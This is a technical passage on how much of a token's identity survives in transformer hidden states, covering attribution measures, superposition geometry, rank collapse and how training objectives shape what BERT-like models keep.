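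Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (*GlobEnc*, 2022) added the second layer normalisation, which follows the feed-forward block, and combined the layers by multiplying matrices, as in rollout. They compared the resulting contributions with a gradient-based importance score in BERT models fine-tuned for classification. For film reviews, vector lengths with the residual connection gave a rank correlation of 0.73. Adding the first layer normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. They found that a few unusually large or small gains in the two normalisations work in opposite directions, and suspect that their effects partly cancel.

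This casts some doubt on the 18.8% figure, which counts only the first normalisation. The 22.3% figure, which counts neither normalisation, may summarise a layer better. But the test is not neutral, because its standard of importance is itself a gradient. GlobEnc also leaves out most of the feed-forward block's effect.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to lengths altogether. A long vector may point away from the output and contribute little to where it ends up, and a few oversized entries can dominate a vector's length. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each part comes to the block's whole output. If $y_i$ is the output and $t_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part from position $j$, the contribution is

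$$c_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{i\leftarrow k}\rVert_1\big)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. A part that brings the sum no closer to $y_i$ gets zero.

"Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer" tested ALTI by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and recording how far the probability of BERT's original prediction fell. A larger fall means the method was better at finding tokens the prediction depends on. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient method, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. Including the second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI, probably because ALTI does not square a vector's entries, as the ordinary measure of length does,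 and squaring magnifies oversized entries.

A third method removes one token's contribution and measures the effect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which replaces a token's value vector with zeros, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer. The token's score is the cosine distance between the new and original outputs. Because these outputs are taken after the feed-forward block, the score includes that block's effect.

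Each test sentence had a masked word whose form depended on another word, as in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do", not "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding word. Raw attention weights ranked the deciding words worse than random scores did. The vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues, with the first normalisation included, made it look as if BERT could not use these words, but Value Zeroing gave them high scores. A contribution that looks small in the attention block can therefore have a large effect by the end of the layer.

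The feed-forward block can change how much each token contributes to a hidden state, because its input is already a mixture and its non-linear function can strengthen some contributions and weaken others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured this with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from zero to the actual input, so that the contributions sum exactly to the output. They listed the contributions of all tokens to all positions before and after the feed-forward network, and subtracted the rank correlation between the two lists from 1. The result, which is 0 if the order stays the same, averaged 0.21 in BERT. Typical changes strengthened the links between the pieces of one word or the words of a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalisation around the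 feed-forward network partly undid the network's effect.

None of these tests directly measures how much of the hidden state at an ordinary position comes from its own token. The tests of GlobEnc and ALTI concern which tokens influence a final prediction. Value Zeroing cannot measure the own-token share even in principle, because the residual connection still passes on the token's old vector in full.

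### Compounding twelve blocks

If an attention block takes 18.8% from context, it keeps 81.2%. Twelve such blocks in a row keep

$$0.812^{12}\approx 0.082,$$

or about 8%, which is close to the 10.7% from Hidden Token Attribution. Light mixing in each block is therefore compatible with heavy mixing over the whole network. More layers can mean more mixing overall even if each block mixes less. BERT's larger version has a mean mixing ratio of only 14.9%, but after its 24 blocks the same calculation leaves about 2%. The smallest version has a ratio of 37.3% and only two blocks, which leaves 39%.

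The close match at layer 12 is partly luck, as the earlier layers show.

| After layer | Own-token share by compounding | Median by Hidden Token Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 30.6% |
| 6 | 29% | 14.4% |
| 12 | 8% | 10.7% |

By the gradient measure, most of the loss occurs in the first layer, and each of the last six layers removes only about 5% of what remains. The compounded figure falls by the same proportion at every layer. BERT's mixing ratio is higher in earlier layers than in later ones, which would bring the two curves closer but would not close the gap at layer 1.

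The calculation is also sensitive to the starting figure. Starting from 22.3% instead of 18.8% gives a result of about 5%. The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which can raise or lower the token's share after every attention block.

Another omission is easier to estimate. Some of what "dog" gives to its neighbours comes back to it in later layers. Take the adjustable form of rollout, $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha A$, and suppose for simplicity that attention spreads evenly over $n$ tokens. The own-token share after $L$ layers is then

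$$(1-\alpha)^L+\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^L}{n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.19$, $n=58$ and $L=12$, the first term is 8.0% and the second, mostly material that returns through other positions, is 1.6%. Real attention favours nearby tokens, so more would probably return. With rollout's original equal split, $\alpha=0.5$, the first term shrinks to 0.02% and the total is just under 1.8%, barely above an equal share of $1/58$. Whether a token still stands out in its own state therefore depends on the assumed value of $\alpha$.

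Multiplying percentages also wrongly assumes that the length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their lengths. The context's part may point against the token's part and cancel some of it, or point the same way and reinforce it, and a single percentage doesn't show which. The two figures also come from different data. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over long Wikipedia texts with some tokens masked, whereas Brunner and colleagues took medians over shorter, unmasked sentence pairs. Text length probably matters little for the mixing ratio, which was stable across datasets, but it does affect the gradient-based shares.

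These figures do not apply directly to causal models. The first token in a causal model attends only to itself, so its own-token share is 100% at every layer, while the thousandth token can draw on 999 others. An average over positions therefore depends heavily on the length of the text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout in these models favours early tokens, which every later position can attend to, and recommend correcting for the number of visible positions. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2023 study included two small causal models, GPT-2 and OPT. In GPT-2, the feed-forward networks changed the order of contributions less than in BERT (0.15 against 0.21), and layer normalisation changed it more (0.38 against 0.27). A calculation that covers only attention blocks might therefore miss different amounts in the two kinds of model.

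### What a share measures

An own-token share of 10.7% is based on gradients, which describe how the hidden state responds to tiny changes in the input embedding. It does not mean that the hidden state has kept 10.7% of the information about its token. Replacing "dog" with "cat" is a larger change, and the gradient at "dog" need not predict its effect.

A hidden state can identify a word even when Hidden Token Attribution assigns nearly all of the state to context. Suppose a model has a single input number $x$, which is 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and its hidden state is $\tanh(10x)$, a curve that rises steeply near zero and is almost flat elsewhere. The state is very close to 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", so it identifies the word. But the slope at both points is practically zero, so if the context adds even a small term to the state, Hidden Token Attribution will assign the context nearly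 the whole share. Conversely, if the state is $\sin(\pi x)$, it is zero for both words and cannot distinguish them, although the slope at both points is steep.

Vector lengths have a similar limitation. A large component shared by every token makes the token's own part longer and lowers the mixing ratio, but it doesn't help distinguish "dog" from "cat". A short component may be enough to identify the token if it differs from word to word.

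## Why a small share can be enough

In 30% of BERT's last-layer states, Hidden Token Attribution gives another token a larger share than the position's own token, yet a linear map still identifies the position's own token in most of these states. These correctly identified cases make up at least 23% of all tokens, or 28% if errors are independent of whether the token is outweighed. Brunner and colleagues found the same kind of gap between attribution and recoverability in earlier layers. They asked whether some dimensions of the hidden state matter more than others, but did not test this.

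For the 70% of tokens that are the largest contributor to their own hidden state, the geometry of high-dimensional sums is enough to explain how a token can be identified when it contributes only a tenth of that state. For the other 30%, this geometry is not enough, and the explanation depends on where attention places the context within the vector.

### Random directions barely interfere

Suppose that each token in a text has a random vector $v_j$ of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and that the hidden state at position $i$ is a weighted sum of them:

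$$h=\sum_j w_j v_j .$$

If the position's own token has a weight of 0.107 and the remaining 0.893 is divided equally among 57 other tokens, each of those has a weight of about 0.016. These weights are based on BERT's median own-token share and average text length. The calculation shows what is geometrically possible and does not simulate BERT, because a gradient-based share is not literally a weight in a sum.

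A lookup scores each candidate by its dot product with $h$. For the correct token, the score is

$$h\cdot v_i = w_i+\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the signal, 0.107, and the second is interference from the context. Two random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each of the 57 neighbours therefore shifts the score by about 0.0006, up or down. Because the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and their total is typically about $0.0006\times\sqrt{57}\approx 0.004$, compared with 0.032 if they all had the same sign. The signal is therefore 25 times as large as the typical interference.

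The wrong candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Typical score | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| The position's own token | 0.107 | ±0.004 |
| Another token in the text | 0.016 | ±0.006 |
| A word that is not in the text | 0 | ±0.006 |
| The best of 30,000 words not in the text | 0.024 | |

The last row extends the lookup to a vocabulary about the size of BERT's. Some wrong word will score fairly high by chance, but the highest of 30,000 random scores is only about four times their typical size. The correct token still scores more than four times as high as its best rival, and it would score well above that rival even with an own-token share of 5%.

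The individual neighbours, by contrast, score only 0.016. Some absent words score higher by chance, so a full-vocabulary lookup would not find the neighbours. The token stands out because its weight is concentrated in one direction, while the context's larger total weight is spread over 57 directions.

### When one neighbour outweighs the token

If a single neighbour has a weight of 0.2 and the token's own weight stays at 0.107, the neighbour scores about 0.2 and the token about 0.107. The random variation is far too small to reverse that order. In this model, an untrained lookup would misidentify almost every token that a neighbour outweighs, so it could get at most about 70% right in BERT's last layer.

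A trained map would do no better as long as the neighbour's vector entered the sum in the same form as the token's own. Take a toy model with two words and two-dimensional vectors:

$$\text{dog}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{hairy}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the token's own weight at the position of "dog" is 0.1 and the weight of "hairy" is 0.2, the sum is $(-0.1,-0.2)$. "Hairy" alone would produce the same vector with a weight of 0.1. Because both situations lead to the same state, no map can tell them apart.

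Real attention does not add the neighbour's vector in its original form, however. As the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues makes explicit, a context vector first goes through a head's value matrix and output matrix, whereas the residual connection copies the position's own vector unchanged. Write $M$ for the product of the value and output matrices, and suppose that it keeps only the second coordinate:

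$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=0.1\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}+0.2\,M\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The untrained lookup still fails. The dot product of $h$ with "dog" is $0.1-0.4=-0.3$, and with "hairy" it is $+0.3$. But the context has left the first coordinate alone, and a linear map can rebuild the whole vector from that coordinate:

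$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Gh=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.2\end{pmatrix}=0.1\times\text{dog}.$$

The same $G$ works at the position of "hairy" with "dog" as the heavy neighbour, where the state is $(-0.1,0.2)$ and the output is $0.1\times$ "hairy". It would also work if the neighbour's weight were 2 or 200, because $G$ maps everything that attention adds to zero. A linear reader's success depends on whether some directions are free of context, not on how large the context is in other directions.

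### How a linear map amplifies quiet directions

In the toy model, the first coordinate is always 0.1 or −0.1, while the second ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, depending on the two words. If all four combinations of words are equally common, the first coordinate accounts for only about 5% of the variance of the hidden states, but it is the one that identifies the token. An untrained lookup weights all coordinates equally, so its scores depend mostly on the second.

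A trained map learns a separate gain for each direction. Suppose that the input embeddings have variance 1 along some direction, that the hidden state contains them scaled down by $a$, and that the context adds unrelated variation with variance $n$. If the directions are independent, the map with the smallest squared error multiplies this one by

$$g=\frac{a}{a^2+n}.$$

With $a=0.107$, a quiet direction with $n=0.0001$ has a gain of 9.3, which almost exactly undoes the shrinkage. A crowded direction with $n=1$ has a gain of 0.11. The map therefore weights the quiet direction nearly 90 times as heavily as the crowded one, and its output comes almost entirely from quiet directions. Brunner and colleagues got their best results by minimising cosine distance. The formula is only a guide in that case, but the same principle applies.

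Applying a gain to a direction can't improve its signal-to-noise ratio, since the gain multiplies both signal and noise. A linear map succeeds only if there are enough low-noise directions to tell the candidates apart, but that number can be small. If the embeddings looked random within 64 low-noise directions, two of them would typically have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. The closest of 30,000 wrong words would have a cosine of about 0.5, while the right word's would be close to 1. Picking one entry out of 30,522 takes slightly less than 15 bits of information, which is little for a vector of 768 numbers.

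### Whether BERT keeps such directions

Two findings about BERT fit this account. First, the untrained lookup gets steadily worse after layer 4, while a trained linear map still identifies 93% of tokens at layer 12. Second, the map trained on layer 12 works even better on earlier layers, as expected if it uses quiet directions. The first finding alone could also mean that each layer rotates every vector in the same way, since a linear map could reverse that rotation but an untrained lookup could not. However, a rotation would turn the neighbour's contribution along with the token's own, so the map would still identify the heavier neighbour instead of the token. A rotation would also make the map trained on layer 12 useless on earlier layers.

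The evidence about which directions attention changes is less direct. Brunner and colleagues prove that the vectors one head can contribute span at most 64 dimensions, because the value matrix maps each input to 64 numbers. A single head therefore leaves at least 704 of the 768 dimensions unchanged. But each BERT layer has 12 heads, which together can span all 768 dimensions (12 × 64) in a single block. The architecture therefore allows for directions that attention changes little, but doesn't guarantee them.

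In trained models, attention tends to favour some directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compared singular values, which measure how widely a set of vectors spreads along each of its main axes. In the attention outputs, 74.7% of the singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, against 100% in the residual stream. The paper attributes much of the difference to the output matrix, which compresses the heads' results. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found that the value vectors in Llama 70B have a low "stable rank" in every layer. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. One oversized direction is enough to make it low, so it is weaker evidence of unused space. Neither result shows that the copy of the token lies in the directions that attention uses least. Comparing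 probes on attention outputs with probes on the residual stream would test this more directly.

Part of the 23% also has a rival explanation. Gradients do not account for the size of a contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues objected, so some of the neighbours that seem to outweigh a token may add very little to its state. Separate directions would not be needed to explain how those tokens are recovered.

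### Recovering words from a sum of embeddings

Before transformers existed, researchers faced a harder version of the problem. A simple way to represent a sentence is to add up the embeddings of its words, and they asked whether the words could be recovered from that sum.

White, Togneri and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, showed that one can often recover words, though not their order, from the sum of their embeddings. Finding the set of vocabulary vectors whose sum is closest to a given vector is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They proved this by reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of integers add up to zero. Their algorithm is instead greedy, making the best available choice at each step, and they describe its success on a large corpus qualitatively.

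Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, averaged 300-dimensional word vectors and tried to identify the words from a dictionary of 100,000. A nearest-neighbour lookup could recover only two words. LASSO, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, recovered five, and a version that screened candidates over a range of settings recovered 36. They report that a single 600-dimensional vector is enough to recall all 90 fruits on a Wikipedia list.

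Plain lookup managed only two words, partly because all the words in these averages had equal weight and the method had to find every one. A hidden state favours one token, and only that token has to be recovered. But even with equal weights and every word required, the random-vector model would predict about eight words, so the similarities among real word vectors must also make recovery harder.

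The general theory of such problems is *compressed sensing*, which studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums when most of the numbers are zero. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, applied it to text. Let $x$ be a list with one entry for each vocabulary word, giving the number of times the word occurs, and let $A$ be a matrix whose columns are the word vectors. The sum of the embeddings is $z=Ax$. There are far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many lists fit, but one can look for the list with the smallest total size:

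$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad Aw=z .$$

With random vectors, this recovers any list of $k$ words from a vocabulary of $N$ with overwhelming probability if the vectors have at least a constant times $k\log(N/k)$ dimensions. For 58 different words and BERT's vocabulary, $k\log(N/k)$ is about 360. Whether 768 dimensions are enough depends on the constant, but 768 is at least in the right range for storing all the words in a sentence.

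The guarantee depends on the vectors being nearly perpendicular, and trained word vectors are not, because training gives similar words similar vectors. Yet for film reviews, trained vectors achieved near-perfect recovery with half as many dimensions as random ones, contrary to what Arora and colleagues expected. When they drew words at random, the advantage disappeared, and at 200 dimensions trained vectors did worse than random ones. They explain this geometrically. If the search allows only positive weights, it succeeds exactly when some flat surface passes through the vectors of the document's words and leaves the origin and all other words on one side. Words that occur together lie close together, so such a surface is easier to find for real text than for words drawn at random.

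Recovery also depended on the method. Greedy algorithms, which pick the best-matching word first, generally worked poorly with trained vectors, even where the optimisation succeeded. The sum contained the information, but methods that relied on simple dot products had trouble extracting it.

These results show that adding vectors together does not by itself make them unrecoverable. They do not show that a *linear* map can recover the token, because minimising $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is a non-linear procedure. However, identifying one token is easier than listing them all. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) similarly notes that recovering a full bag of words from a compressed vector is strictly harder than recovering dot products, which are all that a lookup needs.

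### Superposition

Interpretability researchers use the same mathematics to describe hidden states in general. They say a model stores features in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the representation of a text $x$ as $f(x)=Az(x)$, where $z(x)$ is a long list of features, only a few of them active. One group of these features could represent the identity of the token at the position, and others could represent what the context contributes.

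*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two requirements that are often conflated under the word "linear". The model must write each feature along a fixed direction, and a later layer must be able to read it with a fixed direction. These two directions need not be the same. Suppose a model writes "cat" along $(1,0)$ and "dog" along $(0.8,0.6)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. Reading with the same vectors gives "dog" a score of 0.8 when only "cat" is present. But the reading vectors $(1,-\tfrac43)$ and $(0,\tfrac53)$ give 1 for their own word and exactly 0 for the other. A trained map can learn such reading vectors, which is its second advantage over an untrained lookup.

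Such a correction also amplifies any other noise in the state. The amplification factor is the length of the reading vectors, which is 1.67 in the example. For two words with cosine $c$, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which rises to about 7 at a cosine of 0.99. In a 768-dimensional space, the correction can exactly separate at most 768 words at once, so some interference must remain with a full vocabulary.

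*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that reading features linearly takes more neurons than compressed sensing with a non-linear decoder. But when few features are active at a time, the number of linearly readable features a layer can store still grows exponentially with its number of neurons. A vocabulary of 30,000 or 200,000 tokens is therefore no obstacle in principle. The theorem is about what a layer could store, and a trained model may arrange its features less well.

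### What happens without the residual copy

In this account, the residual connection is central because it carries the token's own vector past the attention blocks. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that a network made only of attention blocks, with no residual connections, very quickly makes all its vectors identical. This is called *rank collapse* because the matrix whose rows are the hidden states then has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

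To measure it, Dong and colleagues subtract from every row the one vector that best approximates them all, and take the size $r$ of what is left. After $L$ layers, the size is at most

$$C^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r^{\,3^L},$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and the number of heads. Each layer roughly cubes the differences between positions. If $C$ is 1 and $r$ starts at 0.1, it is at most 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. The process feeds on itself. As the vectors become more alike, the positions compute more similar attention weights, so they take more similar averages, and the next vectors are more alike again. In such a network token identity would be gone within a few layers for all practical purposes.

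With residual connections, the output becomes a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips them all. In a model with BERT's 12 layers of 12 heads, one path skips every layer, 144 go through a single head and 9,504 go through two. The path that skips every layer delivers the input embedding unchanged, and Dong and colleagues suggest that short paths like this one prevent the collapse. They also prove that if what the layers add is orthogonal to the input, the differences between positions cannot shrink, however many layers there are. This orthogonality is another form of the condition of separate writing directions. Their proof shows only that infinitely many suitable weight settings exist. They leave open the problem of finding a tight lower bound for networks with residual connections.

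Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that the effect of layer normalisation on rank collapse depends on the value matrices, whereas Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role. If the value matrices are orthogonal, so that they only rotate or reflect vectors, attention with normalisation still collapses exponentially. With other value matrices, normalisation can prevent complete collapse for a broad class of inputs. Wu and colleagues also proved that pure attention collapses in causal models, where all positions can attend to the first token. The collapse is slower if each position attends only to nearby ones.

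Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, also found that vectors at different positions do not inevitably grow more similar with depth, even in existing pre-trained models. Whether they do depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection matrices, the same matrices that determine where attention writes the context.

A high rank in a set of hidden states does not mean that a probe can read the tokens, because rank counts independent directions and ignores distances. Vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place can have full rank. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that if a set of hidden states has less than full rank, adding the attention output to it raises the rank for almost every input, even without the feed-forward blocks. It also proves that layer normalisation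 leaves the rank essentially unchanged under mild conditions. However, the vectors can still converge even if normalisation preserves their rank at every step.

The strength of the residual connections matters as well as their presence. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that, in an untrained network, this strength and the scale of the initial weights together determine whether collapse occurs. In *Force without transmission* (2026), weakening the residual connections was enough to cause a collapse in transformers with 9 to 11 million parameters. Restoring the connections in copies of the collapsed network brought the rank back, but the prediction error did not return to a healthy level, so vectors can become distinct again without containing the information the rest of the network needs.

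### Where the simple model fails

The signal-and-noise calculation assumed random vectors, so that interference mostly cancels. Real embeddings share components, and shared components add up instead.

A shared component can cause errors only when words contain different amounts of it, because equal amounts raise every candidate's score equally. Suppose the component averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.1 from word to word. The scores then vary by 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the token, while the distinctive part of the token's signal is about 0.08. Roughly one word in twenty has enough of the shared component to outscore the correct word, which means more than a thousand words in a vocabulary of 30,000. The word with the most of it would score highest at many positions, as "scenery" may have done in the fine-tuned BERT. A trained map avoids this by removing the shared direction and using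 the other 767.

Topical similarity is harder to remove because its directions vary from text to text. The 57 context tokens have a combined weight of 0.893. If a word absent from the text has an average cosine with these tokens that is 0.12 higher than the correct token's, it gains $0.893\times0.12\approx0.107$, as much as the correct token's entire signal. In a recipe, a word like "dessert" might gain that much over "the" or "two". This similarity makes a single token harder to recover with a plain lookup, although Arora and colleagues found that in real documents it makes the whole set of words easier to recover with the right algorithm.

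Near-synonyms cause fewer errors than one might expect if the context is otherwise random. When a rival has cosine $c$ with the correct token, the gap between their scores shrinks, but so does the noise in the difference, because most of it affects both words equally. The gap, measured in units of its own typical noise, is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}} .$$

This value is 8 for a cosine of 0.8, 4 for 0.95 and 1.8 for 0.99, so only nearly identical vectors are easily confused. The estimate is optimistic for outweighed tokens, because the map can use only the directions that attention has left mostly empty. If "pudding" and "dessert" differ mainly in directions that attention has filled, the map can recover the topic but not the exact word.

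Longer contexts have two opposite effects in the model. If a token's own share stays fixed, more neighbours mean less interference, because the same total weight is spread over more directions. But the share itself may fall. In BERT's last layer, the median token's own share is about six times what it would be if all tokens had equal shares. If that multiple stayed the same at every length, the signal in a text of $n$ tokens would be $6/n$ and the interference about $0.036/\sqrt n$. The ratio of signal to interference would then fall from 22 at 58 tokens to 7 at 512 and below 4 at 2,000, where the highest-scoring of 30,000 wrong words would usually score higher than the correct one.

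Assuming a constant ratio is probably too pessimistic, since the residual connection copies the same vector whatever the length of the text. Kobayashi and colleagues measured almost identical mixing ratios for texts averaging 21 tokens and texts averaging 122. This may not hold for texts of thousands of tokens. Cirrincione cites a proof by Nait Saada and colleagues that a single attention layer can undergo a separate form of rank collapse as the context grows, independently of depth.

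The model also allows context to dilute the token's weight but not remove it. In a real network, a later block can write the negative of the token's vector into the state, and the feed-forward blocks can rewrite the state completely. Exact cancellation is possible, but Cirrincione proves that it happens for almost no inputs if the inputs vary freely. Training, however, adjusts the network's weights to the inputs that occur, and it can push them towards cancellation if removing the token's contribution improves prediction.

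## How the training objective decides what is kept

Whether a model benefits from removing the current token's identity from the hidden state depends on what it has to output at that position. At "dog" in "my dog is hairy", a masked model should output "dog" and a causal model should output "is". But other positions also get information from that hidden state through attention, so the model may need to keep "dog" there for use at "hairy", even if it doesn't need it for the output at "dog". Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, distinguished these two roles and measured what happens to information about the token under different training objectives.

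In a language model, no attention block follows the last layer, so no other position attends to a last-layer state. Any training pressure to preserve a token's identity for use at other positions therefore does not extend to the last layer's output.

### The information bottleneck

Voita and colleagues took their framework from the *information bottleneck*, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. For an input $X$ and a desired output $Y$, the method looks for the representation $T$ with the highest value of

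$$I(T;Y)-\beta\,I(T;X),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit about the input. Information about the input is then worth keeping only if it helps predict the output. On this view, a causal model should lose the current token as far as the next one doesn't depend on it, and a masked model should end up with it.

The information bottleneck is only an analogy, however, because the usual training loss does not penalize retained information. A model with spare capacity can leave unneeded information in its hidden states without increasing the loss. Training favors removing the token's identity only if it interferes with the prediction or takes up space that the model needs.

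### One architecture, three objectives

Voita and colleagues trained three models with the same architecture, data and initial weights. Each had six layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces. One learned to predict the next token, and another learned to restore masked tokens by BERT's procedure. The third learned to translate from English, and they analysed only its encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. A second network, the decoder, produces the translation from the encoder's states, which don't predict anything directly.

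A state consists of continuous numbers and practically never occurs twice, so one cannot simply count which states go with which tokens. Voita and colleagues therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 commonest word pieces and, at each layer, sorted their states into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors with the *k*-means algorithm. With the cluster number $C$ in place of the state, they could estimate the mutual information by counting:

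$$I(C;X)=\sum_{c,x}p(c,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,x)}{p(c)\,p(x)}.$$

The estimate cannot exceed 10 bits. It is highest if every cluster contains only one word piece, and zero if every cluster contains all the word pieces in their usual proportions.

In the causal model, information about the input token falls from layer to layer. It falls much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it falls at first and then recovers in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two stages *context encoding* and *token reconstruction*. They found the same patterns with two language pairs, with training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, and with different initial weights.

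A second test gave very similar curves. For each of 100 common words, the test combined 1,000 of the word's states with 9,000 states of the ten tokens with the most similar embeddings, then measured how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. In a plot of "is", "are", "was" and "were", the four words' states mixed increasingly with depth in the causal model, mixed less in the translation encoder, and stayed separate in the masked model.

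The objective also affected how much tokens influence each other. To measure this, Voita and colleagues blocked the other positions from attending to a token at one layer and recorded how much those positions' states changed. Rare tokens generally had the most influence, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. The team suspected that random replacements during training had trained this model not to rely on a word before using its context. When they randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens while training the other two models, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared in those models too.

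### How information can return to one position

A network computes each layer's states from those of the layer below, so together they cannot contain more information about the text than the lower layer's states did. A single position can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions. If attention copies some information about "dog" into the state at "hairy" in the first layer, it can copy that information back in the fifth. Context can also supply what is missing. If the state at "dog" retains only that the word is a common pet, "barked" elsewhere in the sentence is enough to identify it. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, 2019) attributes the recovery in the masked model to information from other tokens.

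That is the only possible explanation if the true mutual information rises. But the *estimate* can also rise without information from other positions, because *k*-means groups vectors by the directions in which they vary most. In the earlier toy model with "dog" and "hairy", one coordinate identifies the position's own token but is either 0.1 or −0.1, while the other ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. Sorting the four possible states into two clusters therefore groups them by the neighbouring word. Each cluster contains one "dog" and one "hairy", so the estimate is zero, although a linear map recovers the token every time. If a later layer made the first coordinate ten times as large, the clusters would match the tokens and the estimate would rise to one bit, even though the layer had added no information.

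Likewise, the decline in the causal model shows that token identity no longer determines which states lie close together, but the identity may still be recoverable from directions along which the states vary less.

### Memory or prediction

When a masked language model processes unmasked text, the input token and the correct output are the same word. A probe that finds "dog" in the last layer may therefore be detecting either a trace of the input or the model's prediction from the context "my … is hairy".

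An ideal masked model would use both memory and context to reproduce a visible token. Among the positions it picks for prediction, BERT's training procedure leaves as many tokens unchanged as it replaces with random ones. Suppose that the random tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of $V$ entries, and that the context alone gives the visible token a probability of $p$. The chance that the visible token is the original is then about

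$$\frac{p}{p+1/V}.$$

With $V=30{,}000$ and $p=0.001$, this is 97%. The model should confidently reproduce a word that has a one-in-a-thousand chance based on context alone, which requires keeping information about the input token. It should give the visible word a probability below 50% only if $p$ is below 1 in 30,000.

Results from training also suggest that models reproduce visible tokens partly from memory. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) followed ALBERT through pre-training and found that it learned to reproduce visible tokens much faster and more accurately than to predict masked ones. BERT learned similarly. If the models used context alone, they should have been no better at reproducing visible tokens than at predicting masked ones.

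To separate the input token from the prediction, Voita and colleagues prepared text as in masked training and analysed only positions where a random token had replaced the original. If "table" replaces "hairy", the input token is "table" and the model should predict "hairy". Information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the original token rose. The top layers of the masked model therefore build up a prediction, and the recovery on ordinary text may reflect that prediction rather than regained information about the input.

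But the test covers only visible tokens that the model should discard, since a random word rarely fits. It doesn't show that the model discards a fitting word and then predicts it again. Rare but correct words would be a better test of memory, because context seldom predicts them. Voita and colleagues found that the states of rare tokens changed more than those of frequent ones during the reconstruction stage, which they attribute to the extra work of recreating a rare word.

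BERT's output layer sometimes decodes a hidden state as a predicted word instead of the input word, even when the input word fits the sentence. Kao and colleagues applied the output layer to hidden states from "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", and at layer 11 it decoded the opening "it" as "album". "Album" suits the sentence but does not occur in it, so the output layer must have been decoding a prediction.

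### Why BERT's identifiability shows no recovery

Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's identifiability rate declines with depth, to 93% at layer 12, and does not rise again in the final layers. One reason may be that a trained linear map can amplify low-variance directions, which clustering cannot do. If the map still identifies nearly every token in the middle layers, the rate has little room to rise later.

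The choice of candidates also matters. Voita and colleagues included both "is" and "was" as candidates, but Brunner and colleagues searched only within the same sentence, where the two words seldom appear together.

The score of Brunner and colleagues' untrained lookup doesn't rise again in the top layers either, but it also falls when a layer keeps a token's identity and only encodes it differently from the input embeddings. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing states only with other states from the same layer.

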